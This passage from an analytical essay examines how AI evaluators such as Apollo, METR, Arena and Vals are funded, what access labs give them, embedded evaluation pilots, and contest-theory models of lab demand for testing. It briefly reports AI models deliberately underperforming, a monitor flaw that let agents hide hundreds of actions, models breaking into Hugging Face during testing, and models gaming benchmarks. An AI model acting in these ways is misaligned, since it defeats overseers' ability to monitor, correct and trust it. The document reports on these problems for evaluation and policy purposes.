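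Commercial customers may, however, draw Apollo away from the problem it was set up to study, which is whether future models would deceive the people training them. Hardly any companies will pay for that research, while plenty will pay to stop an agent from deleting a database. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions it expects to carry over to much more capable systems. If they do, its customers will also be funding safety research. Otherwise, Apollo will have become mainly a software company that also does some research.

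To guard against that, Apollo reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is that large, for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate lets them put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warnings about the pace of AI. Mission directors have a say in board decisions, but unless their seats carry a veto, the other directors can outvote them. They hold one of three seats now and would hold two on a board of six. Apollo says it is working on further mechanisms.

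Like data sellers with their benchmarks, Apollo has a conflict of interest. It evaluates labs' monitoring systems and sells monitoring itself, so a finding that a lab's monitors are weak would advertise its product. But Apollo could lose the lab's cooperation by judging it harshly, and that cooperation probably matters more to it at present than the advertising.

### Why access works like payment

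All three organisations depend on the labs for access that they cannot buy. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the models it intends to release. When a test calls for it, OpenAI also provides early checkpoints, versions that answer harmful requests, or a view of the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. Evaluators with this access can learn things that other outsiders can't, and their findings attract donors, recruits and further invitations. The lab can decline to provide this free access next time, much as a client can decline to renew a contract.

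In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said that labs now give them days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. Several organisations often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap.

Testers with less access time are less likely to find rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose three organisations equally share a connection that can handle 20 attempts at a time, and each attempt takes two hours. Each organisation gets 80 attempts a day. If the model does something dangerous once in 500 attempts on average, a tester with five days has 400 attempts and a 55% chance of seeing it at least once. Four weeks would allow 2,240 attempts and raise the chance to about 99%. Shortening the access period therefore makes a bad finding less likely, even if the lab hides nothing.

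Evaluators bear some costs even when labs are generous. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on them.

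Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that since labs give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He blamed the short testing windows and limited connections on this dependence. Chan did not accuse any lab of punishing critics, but even without punishment, an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. Competition makes labs less patient with outside testing as they race to release, but it also means an evaluator that falls out with one lab can still work with others.

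Labs also have a say over what evaluators publish. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, an evaluator's work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may use it for research but not commercially, and needs written approval before publishing. Under another excerpt, results aren't confidential if they come from a model version the public can already use. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result. The ban on commercial use also prevents the evaluator from selling its findings a second time, which Design Arena does with its preference data.

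### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a lab, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the idea caught on because most earlier outside tests gave evaluators no access to the systems that a lab runs internally, so they could hardly judge whether its safeguards worked. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a finished model could never have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

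OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each send one researcher to examine its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August that year. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose any redactions.

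A separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident was even more hurried. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

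#### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI responded by promising "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share alone is at least $200 million a year on average, about four times the total listed donations to Epoch AI since 2022.

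Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says pooled or government money should replace this arrangement in the long run, and acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. Comparing the two evaluators' reports would be interesting because Anthropic would be paying only one of them.

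On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". Under their minimum standard, frontier AI companies must not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint group with Accenture, built around Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An alarming report about Claude from one part of Accenture would make it harder for another part to help businesses adopt Claude.

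#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI chose smaller and more specialised evaluators, and on 16 November announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work.

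In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, but METR's rules bar it from accepting. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as hired by OpenAI but does not state the fee.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

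Access is the weaker part of the deal. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI safety researcher who had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

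By early December Apollo itself had joined the disagreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the plan, that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how far apart they are. But Apollo's public criticism of OpenAI during the pilot is evidence against the idea that evaluators always keep quiet to protect their access.

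### Publicity or groundwork for regulation

Some critics think labs benefit more from these evaluations than the public does. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that labs decide which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards, and that they have used mildly frightening results to their own advantage. He warns that people may get used to alarming findings, and that politicians may stop trusting evaluations that look like part of a lab's publicity. A harsher criticism is that if no rule stops a lab from releasing a model that does badly, a bad result does the lab little harm, and outside testing still makes the lab look responsible. Testing one model at a time also leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company could instead have to prove that it is safe.

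OpenAI's pilots give this argument some support. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If so, OpenAI could still say it had brought in independent assessors. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, would have to establish.

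Defenders reply that a legislature can't usefully order an inspection that nobody knows how to carry out. Somebody first has to work out which records to ask for, how to protect trade secrets and how long the job takes, and then train people to do it. At the moment, only the labs can provide the practice. The Illinois law that requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028 will need competent auditors. METR's record supports this argument, since it prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Outside reviewers also changed how OpenAI estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In both cases, though, the companies chose to make the changes.

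The two sides disagree mainly about whether the practice leads to stricter rules or replaces them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that it will replace them, because a practice developed on the labs' terms can become the standard, including its limits on staff interviews and publication. Evaluators can make that less likely by publishing their terms and what the labs refused them. A lawmaker who reads Apollo's terms can see which of OpenAI's powers to remove, starting with its power to choose which employees the evaluators may question.

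## Why competing developers create demand for outside tests

METR can do without the labs' money because donors pay its salaries. Arena, Design Arena and Vals AI have no donors, so their prospects in an industry with fewer labs depend on why labs buy tests in the first place. The case that these firms need several competing labs consists of four claims:

1. Labs supply much of the commercial evaluators' income.
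2. Labs buy evaluations largely because they have rivals.
3. With fewer rivals, labs would buy less.
4. Other buyers would not make up the loss.

If all four claims are true, a wave of mergers or failures among the labs would shrink the evaluation business too. The fourth claim depends on what businesses, governments and insurers would pay, so studying the labs can't settle it. The other three are about the labs themselves, and the evidence for them is uneven.

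### How much of the money comes from labs

No commercial evaluator has published how its income divides between labs and other customers. LMArena wrote in January that it earns its revenue from labs and businesses, and the three customers it named, OpenAI, Google and xAI, are all labs. Labs also have more reason to pay than businesses do. A bank can use LMArena's leaderboard for free to see which chatbot people prefer, but a lab can't use it to learn how people will like a model it hasn't released yet.

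The labs' share of income is harder to estimate at Vals AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, described payment by model developers as the basis of Vals's business, but added that other customers use the results to choose models. Artificial Analysis also has business subscribers, so only part of its income depends on competition among the labs.

So the first claim is very likely true of Arena and Design Arena, plausible for Vals, and uncertain for Artificial Analysis. The exact share matters because a firm that gets 80% of its income from labs would lose 40% of its income if they halved their spending. A firm that gets 30% from labs would lose 15%, which it could make up within a year if it were growing.

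### Choosing which checkpoint to release

LMArena attributed the surge in demand to competition between labs. In the same announcement, it said that labs use its evaluations to improve their models for real uses and users' preferences, which a lab would want to do even without rivals. Labs use scores to pick a checkpoint, advertise the release, and convince business customers, and rivalry may matter more for some of these uses than for others.

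A lab close to a release usually has several candidate checkpoints. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmarks as fairly cheap and quick, so developers may run them throughout a model's development to check its progress often. To find out what people like, developers can ask a crowd. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Arena, wrote that labs release models there when they "need to know if their latest model actually works" (*Investing in LMArena*, 2025).

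Every battle on Arena must include a public model, so a lab can't test two unreleased candidates directly against each other. It compares them through their shared opponents. Suppose candidate A wins 56% of its battles against a set of public models and candidate B wins 53% against the same set. By the Elo formula, A is about 42 points above those opponents and B about 21 points above them, so A leads B by about 21 points. The lab would learn this just as well if all the opponents were its own older models, so it doesn't need rivals' models to choose a checkpoint.

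Rivals affect how many candidates are worth testing. Suppose a lab can make any number of candidates, their true ratings vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tests measure those ratings exactly. The best of two candidates will be 5.6 points above the average in expectation, the best of four 10.3 points, and the best of eight 14.2 points. Going from four candidates to eight doubles the bill and gains about 4 points. A lab that is 3 points behind Google might pay for that, but a lab with nobody to overtake would probably stop at four or two.

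Labs also had a reason to look for new tests that had little to do with rank. According to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, Arena launched its paid product just as labs were realising that their models had found ways to score well on tests without deserving to. A lab needs to know about this whatever its rank, or it will release a worse model than it thinks it has. Competition may have made the problem worse, because a lab under pressure to show high scores has more reason to train towards the tests.

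### Advertising the release

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is the best evidence on how labs use scores in public. It lists every benchmark that 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. The developers mentioned no benchmarks for 27 of the releases and 231 different benchmarks across the other 112.

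Very few of the 231 benchmarks were common to the whole industry. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in about a quarter of them and the fifteenth in 16%. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Reuse was more common among closed models, which only their developers can run. For those models, 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared just once.

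Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. Ten of these came from OpenAI, and more than half of the 36 were new in 2025.

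Criticism of a benchmark did little to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found came after that report. They concluded that the benchmarks in announcements work mostly as "flexible narrative devices", which developers choose to suit their market position.

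This partly supports the second claim, since developers pick tests to impress, and a company with no rivals has less need to impress. But it fits badly with the idea that labs mainly want to prove they are ahead of each other. If they did, they would choose tests on which their rivals had also published scores, and for most of these benchmarks no rival had. A lab can run its rivals' models on its own test, but customers then have to trust that it did so fairly.

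The study also shows that a lab can easily advertise its models without paying an evaluator. None of the fifteen most popular benchmarks is a product of Arena, Vals AI or Artificial Analysis, and many are free academic tests that any lab can run in an afternoon. The list may understate the commercial firms' role because Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where Vals AI says labs cite its results. Labs also cite Arena rankings at launch, so the researchers may not have counted a voting ranking as a benchmark. Still, a lab has plenty of cheaper ways to get a flattering score, though running its own tests can't give it a result from an outside evaluator.

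Commercial evaluation firms offer speed as part of their service. Vals can deliver results within hours of getting access to a model, according to *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post by its investors at Andreessen Horowitz. Results are worth much more on launch day, when journalists are writing their comparisons, than a month later.

These announcements reach investors as well as customers. Dave and colleagues simulated the evaluation market and assumed that investors direct capital towards developers with high scores. They didn't measure this, but it is a reasonable assumption for companies that raise money as often as the labs do. A lone lab would want to impress investors too, but those investors would be choosing between AI and other investments, and a ranking of AI models wouldn't help with that.

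### Convincing business customers

A hospital considering buying an AI system has to decide how far to trust the seller's numbers. Midha, explaining why his firm had invested in Arena, wrote that no business will bet its future on systems "evaluated by their own creators". The investment gave him a reason to put it strongly, but Artificial Analysis acts on the same worry. Latent Space described Artificial Analysis's "mystery shopper" policy, under which the firm tests models through accounts that labs can't trace to it, so that a lab can't serve it a better model than ordinary customers get.

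Whether scores persuade businesses is less clear. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study with people who use benchmarks in their work, contains 76 remarks about problems with existing benchmarks, 35 about areas that need more of them, and 14 about areas that already have enough. The interviews took place before any current paid products existed, and one could read them as complaints about the free tests and therefore as evidence of a market opportunity for Vals.

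Business customers would need convincing even if there were only one lab. A hospital would still have to decide whether the model was good enough to use or whether to leave the work to its staff. To decide, it would need an absolute score, such as the percentage of medical records the model summarises without a serious mistake. Vals's tests give such scores, while an Arena rating is meaningful only relative to other models. Vals should therefore lose less than Arena if the labs consolidated.

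Vals's behaviour suggests that comparing models is still a large part of what it sells. Li and colleagues recount that in May 2026 it replaced CorpFin, one of its finance benchmarks, with a test of modelling in Excel because CorpFin no longer separated the models well enough. The old test had lost its value mainly for people who wanted to know which model was better. A bank that only wanted to know whether AI could do the job might have been glad to learn that every model now passed.

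The claim that labs buy outside tests "largely because they have rivals" seems right for advertising, about half right for business customers, and mostly wrong for choosing a checkpoint, except that rivalry makes labs test more candidates. Evaluators' accounts probably contain data that could settle the matter, but no evaluator has published anything like this. If labs bought many more tests in the weeks after a rival's release, and few when the field was quiet, that would be strong evidence for the claim. Dave and colleagues point out that such questions are hard to study because they concern what would have happened otherwise.

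### Counting labs, releases and tests

For the third claim, that fewer rivals would mean less buying, the simplest calculation multiplies four numbers:

revenue from labs = number of labs × releases per lab per year × tests per release × price per test

Sacra ties Arena's growth to how actively labs test and release models, which is roughly the relationship in the formula. Of the four numbers, only the number of releases is based on published data. In 2025, 11 developers made 139 releases, or about 12.6 each. That average is probably too high for the labs that buy the most tests, because 104 of the releases were models whose weights anyone can download, and Baack and colleagues counted a model's major variants as separate releases. The price and the number of tests in the example below are invented, because no evaluator publishes what a private test costs.

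If eight labs each make 12 releases a year and buy five outside tests per release at $150,000 each, testing companies earn 8 × 12 × 5 × $150,000 = $72 million a year. With two labs they earn $18 million, and with one they earn $9 million. Revenue falls by $9 million for each lab that disappears.

For two labs to spend as much as the eight did, the product of the other three numbers (releases per lab, tests per release and price per test) would have to quadruple. That could happen. If each lab went from 12 releases to 18, doubled its tests per release to 10, and paid $200,000 per test, two labs would spend $72 million. But the formula treats these numbers as fixed, and competition would change them. Two labs in a close race might test very often, while a lab with no competition might release a model only once a year.

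### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock modeled situations in which people spend money to win a prize and how much each spends depends on what the others spend. Lobbying and lawsuits are the usual examples. The basic version of his model, which Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*, fits competing labs reasonably well.

Suppose n equal labs compete for a prize worth V. The prize here is the profit from customers who will go to whichever lab looks best, which is much less than the whole AI market. Lab i spends x_i on tests, all the labs together spend X, and lab i's chance of winning is x_i / X. Its expected gain is then (x_i / X) × V − x_i. Each lab picks the amount that is best for it given what the others spend. One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × (X − x_i) / X², so it keeps spending until that quantity has fallen to exactly one dollar. The labs are equal,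 so they all spend the same amount x, and X = n × x. Putting this in gives

x = (n − 1)V / n² for each lab, and (n − 1)V / n for all of them together.

If two labs compete for a prize of $100 million, the formula has each spending $25 million, and neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each wins half the time, which is worth $50 million on average, and is left with $25 million after its spending. If one lab raised its spending to $30 million, its chance of winning would rise to 30/55, worth about $54.5 million, and it would be left with about $24.5 million. If it instead cut its spending to $20 million, it would be left with about $24.4 million.

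| Labs | Spending per lab | Total spending | Total as a share of the eight-lab total | The same share under the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11V | 0.875V | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 76% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 57% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 13% |

In the contest, each remaining lab spends more as others leave, because its own dollars have more effect on who wins. This offsets part of the loss, so going from eight labs to two cuts total spending by 43%, compared with 75% under the simple formula. When the last rival leaves, total spending falls from half the prize to nothing, because a lab without rivals wins even if it spends nothing. If the contest model is roughly right, going from eight labs to seven costs evaluators only about 2% of the prize, so they have far more to fear from going from two to one.

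The result assumes that the labs are equal, choose their spending at the same time, care only about expected profit, and compete for a fixed prize. It also assumes that a lab's chances of winning are proportional to its spending. Applying the model to evaluators requires one more assumption, that they receive a constant share of what the labs spend on competing. Most of that money goes on chips, researchers and training data.

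The assumption that a lab's chances are proportional to its spending has little effect on the comparison between many labs and few. Spending on tests probably has a weak effect on who wins, since having a better AI model matters far more. In a more general version of the calculation, a lab's chances depend on its spending raised to a power r, where r is at most 1, and total spending becomes r(n − 1)V / n. With r = 0.2, eight labs spend a total of 0.175V and two spend 0.1V. Both totals are much smaller than before, but two labs still spend 57% as much as eight.

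Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, ask why a contest would have few players. One answer is that entering is expensive, as it is in frontier AI. Suppose the prize is $100 million, entering costs $20 million, and each lab's earnings before that cost equal the prize divided by the square of the number of labs. Two labs would earn $25 million each, so both enter. Three would earn about $11 million each, so the third stays out. The two labs spend $50 million on the contest and $40 million on entering, which together use up 90% of the prize. The race is almost as expensive as a crowded one would be, but evaluators can't earn any of the $40 million. If the number of labs falls because training gets more expensive, total spending on AI could look as high as ever while the part that pays for tests shrinks.

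Both calculations also leave out how having fewer labs would affect the evaluators' product. Midha described Arena, which had more than 400 models when he wrote, as a flywheel in which more models attract more users, whose votes attract more models. With fewer labs, visitors would have less reason to use Arena instead of a lab's own site, and Arena would have fewer votes to sell to the remaining labs.

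### If the prize grows

The contest model holds the prize V fixed, but the market for AI has been growing quickly, and the customers of a lab that closes are still in the market. To match the total spending of eight labs, two labs would need a prize 1.75 times as large (0.875 / 0.5). If the prize doubled, the two would spend more on tests than the eight had. A doubling within a few years is quite possible, which seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that moderate consolidation would hurt evaluators.

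However, *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) shows that a larger prize can reduce spending in a contest as well as increase it. A lab that already earns a great deal may care less about winning a bit more. With only one lab, spending in the basic model is zero whatever the size of the prize.

### If the rivals are unequal

Labs differ in how well they turn money into a lead. Cornes and Hartley model two rivals that get a and b units of effect from each dollar. Together, the rivals spend 2ab / (a + b)² of the prize's value. That share is 0.5 when they are equally effective, 0.375 when one is three times as effective as the other, and 0.18 when one is nine times as effective. A market with a dominant lab and a distant second would be much worse for evaluators than a close race between two, because the labs would spend less on competing.

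Inequality also changes the starting point, which weakens the third claim. In Corchón's version with unequal players, those who are too far behind spend nothing. Suppose there are two strong labs and six weak ones, and the weak ones get half as much effect from each dollar. The two strong labs then spend 0.5V between them, and the other six spend nothing. If the six went out of business, total spending on tests wouldn't change, even though the number of labs had fallen from eight to two.

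Some weaker labs do buy tests, perhaps partly because there are many contests they could win. Arena ranks models separately on text, code, images and other tasks, and a lab that is far behind on one list can be a contender on another. A smaller lab may also compete on price, against different companies. The number of labs that matters to an evaluator is the number with a real chance of winning something it measures, which is harder to count than the number of companies.

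### If only one lab is left

The zero at the bottom of the table is too low, because a lab without competitors would still compare its new model with its old one. It would also have to advertise, since customers happy with last year's model would need a reason to pay more for this year's.

A lab can compare versions of its own model without an outside evaluator. OpenAI can show some ChatGPT users answers from two versions and ask which they prefer, at almost no cost. It needs Arena to compare its model with Gemini. Without competing models, Arena would no longer offer a comparison that labs can't make themselves. An evaluator with rare expertise, in virology for example, would be in a better position, because labs would still lack that expertise.

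Corchón also covers contests in which spending makes the prize bigger, which lets us add diagnostic demand to the model. Suppose the prize is $100 million, a lab's chances depend on the square root of its spending on tests, and a lab that spends x million also earns an extra 4√x million because its model works better. Eight labs then spend about $100 million in total, two spend about $44 million, and one spends $4 million. The multiplier of 4 is arbitrary, but the example illustrates that a lone lab keeps buying tests as long as the improvement to its model is worth more than they cost, though it may spend far less than competing labs spend in total.

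Demand for outside tests would fall as labs closed even if labs had no competitive motive for testing. If each of eight labs paid only to find faults in its own models and seven of them closed, seven-eighths of that spending would disappear, unless the survivor tested more because it had more customers to lose. The simple formula better describes this fault-finding demand, and the contest better describes demand that comes from rivalry. When the number of labs falls from eight to two, fault-finding demand falls by 75% in the formula, while competitive demand falls by 43% in the contest. When the number falls from two to one, fault-finding demand halves and competitive demand disappears.

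In the example with $72 million of lab spending, two equal labs would leave a gap of $31 million to $54 million a year, depending on which kind of demand the money came from. A single lab would leave a gap of at least $63 million. The fourth claim is, in effect, that businesses, governments and insurers would not fill the gap. Some businesses would also have less reason to buy evaluations, because they pay evaluators to help them choose between labs.

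## Dependence on a few large customers

Customer concentration is the share of a firm's revenue that comes from its few largest customers. High concentration gives those customers buyer power, the ability to get better terms than the seller would otherwise accept, because the seller needs them more than they need the seller. If the number of AI labs fell from eight to two, evaluators would be in a weaker position even if total spending on outside tests stayed the same, because either lab could withdraw half the money.

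### What outsiders know about the customers

Arena's known customers are OpenAI, Google, xAI and, according to The Information, Microsoft, but nobody has published any customer's share of its revenue. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* infers from Arena's fast growth that its early revenue came from a few large contracts with labs and big businesses. That seems likely, because Arena would have needed 2,000 customers paying $50,000 a year to reach its $100 million run rate, which is a lot for a new sales team to sign in nine months. At $10 million per customer per year, it would have needed ten. The growth rate doesn't show how many of the large customers were labs.

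Sacra reports that Design Arena gets most of its revenue from contracts with a small number of frontier labs, which it doesn't name, and that losing one or two of them could materially reduce that revenue. Few labs are willing to pay millions of dollars a year for preference data, so Design Arena couldn't easily replace a lab that left. If six labs paid equal shares of its estimated $60 million run rate, each would be paying $10 million a year.

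Even less is public about who pays Vals AI. Five labs have cited its results in their model cards, but a lab can cite a score without having paid for it. Vals says its number of customers has doubled, but doesn't give the number or the size of its largest contract.

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. All three evaluators are private, so their investors may know what share of revenue each customer provides, but the labs' competitors and the readers of the rankings don't.

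### What losing one customer costs

An evaluator with six equal customers gets about 17% of its revenue from each. With two equal customers, it gets 50% from each.

Losing a large customer reduces an evaluator's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue. Suppose an evaluator earns $60 million a year and can't quickly cut the $48 million it spends on staff, model fees and a free public site. If one of six equal-sized customers leaves, revenue falls to $50 million and the firm still makes a profit of $2 million. If one of two leaves, revenue falls to $30 million and the firm loses $18 million a year.

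A customer that knows this can ask for a discount. In the two-customer case, the evaluator needs $18 million from the second customer to cover its costs, so that customer could cut its $30 million bill by 40% before the evaluator started losing money. With six customers, the evaluator could refuse any discount, because the other five would cover its costs if the customer left. A reduced fee is better than no fee in both cases, so the evaluator has some reason to agree. But an evaluator that can cover its costs without the customer can also consider what its other customers would ask for if they heard about the discount.

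Assuming equal shares understates the risk if one customer pays much more than the others. If the largest of six customers provides 40% of revenue and the others provide 12% each, losing the largest does nearly as much damage as losing one of two equal customers. So the doubling at Vals could have made it less dependent on its largest customer, or more dependent if one of the new customers was very large.

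### Ways to press an evaluator

A large customer can put pressure on an evaluator in several ways without leaving. For example, because Arena bills by use, a lab that wants a lower rate can send it fewer models for testing for a month or two while negotiating.

Secrecy also helps labs when they negotiate with evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that labs and evaluators almost always negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, so regulators and the public rarely see the scope, access or publication rights. Sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. An evaluator that doesn't know what terms its competitors accepted can't tell whether a lab's demand is normal. Epoch AI was in this position when it agreed not to name OpenAI as the funder of FrontierMath.

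A lab can also delay or withdraw access. METR receives access in return for its work, but access matters to commercial firms too. If a lab gave Vals access a week after a launch, Vals's fast results would lose most of their value, and the delay would not hurt the lab.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access the test needs. It counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the grant lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its resources had at most partial independence. Arena's situation is very different, but METR's free tokens are the same kind of resource as those credits.

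Evaluators may soften their findings even if no lab threatens them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this may happen when they depend on a developer for future work, and suggests rotation as one safeguard. If rotation means replacing one evaluation firm with another, it depends on having several labs. An evaluator that has to leave one of six labs can look for work at the other five, but if there were only one lab, rotation would end its income from labs.

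Dave and colleagues call this risk "evaluator capture", in which an evaluator's dependence on the companies it rates makes its information less useful to everyone else. They simulated a market for 40 rounds, giving the evaluator a budget made up of submission fees from developers and money from funders. They compared only two pairs of runs in which language models made the decisions, and these did not show the shift in market share towards safety-minded developers that they had hypothesised from a simpler version of the simulation. Two pairs are too few to settle much, so the case for capture still relies mostly on reasoning about incentives and on the history of other industries.

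### Testing in-house

A lab's most believable threat against an outside evaluator is to do the testing itself, since labs already run 68% of the evaluations in their own system cards. In the typical risk assessment described by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a lab's internal teams assess both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, and outside tests "complement and support" that work. A lab could drop the outside tests without interrupting its own process.

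#### The labs' evaluation tools

OpenAI offers an evaluation service and a product called Guardrails, which checks for invented facts, policy violations by agents, and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Anthropic's developer console lets developers test prompts in different scenarios. Google's platform for business agents includes more than 20 ready-made metrics.

The labs offer these tools mainly to their customers, which also makes it harder for evaluators to depend less on labs. To do that, evaluators have to sell to businesses, and the labs now offer those businesses a substitute. Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* points out that a team already building on OpenAI or Google can start testing there without choosing another supplier. Sacra expects independent firms to keep customers that use several companies' models or have difficult cases. A bank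 deciding whether to leave Google, for instance, would be unwise to rely only on Google's tests.

#### Private usage data

Sacra's *Labs Internalizing Evaluation Processes* lists what a lab can see that Arena can't: real customers' sessions, failed attempts to use tools, safety incidents and internal prompts. A lab can also see whether a user copied the code or asked the same question again. This may be better evidence than a vote, since people can vote for an attractive web page without having to publish it. Companies such as Canva and Figma can see which designs their users edit, export or discard, and Sacra thinks labs could collect similar data through their own design products.

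A lab's usage data covers only people who use its own products. If a group of lawyers leaves ChatGPT for Claude, OpenAI stops seeing their work just when it would most like to know what went wrong. A lab also has no usage data for a model that nobody has used yet, so it has to try an unfinished model on some of its customers.

#### Automated judges

The automated judges that could cost Arena business, by predicting how people would vote, don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in a share p of comparisons, and the judge picks the wrong answer at random in a share e of them. The judge will then prefer A in a share

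p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

If p is 55% and e is 20%, the judge picks A in 53% of comparisons. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 3. Detecting the smaller lead takes about (5/3)², or 2.8, times as many comparisons, which matters little when comparisons are cheap.

Errors that favour one model are more serious. Suppose the judge favours long answers more than people do, and B writes longer answers. If this takes another 6 points from A, A's score falls to 47% and B ranks first. Running the judge more times would only make the lab more confident in the wrong order. The lab needs fresh human votes on the new models to catch the mistake.

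Design Arena runs the same risk as Arena when it licenses its preference data. Automated graders still assess design badly, but Sacra suggests this data could be used to train judges of design.

#### When building becomes cheaper than buying

An in-house testing operation has large fixed costs, so it suits a lab that tests a lot. In the contest model, each surviving lab spends more as its rivals disappear, but some of that spending could go to in-house testing instead of outside evaluators.

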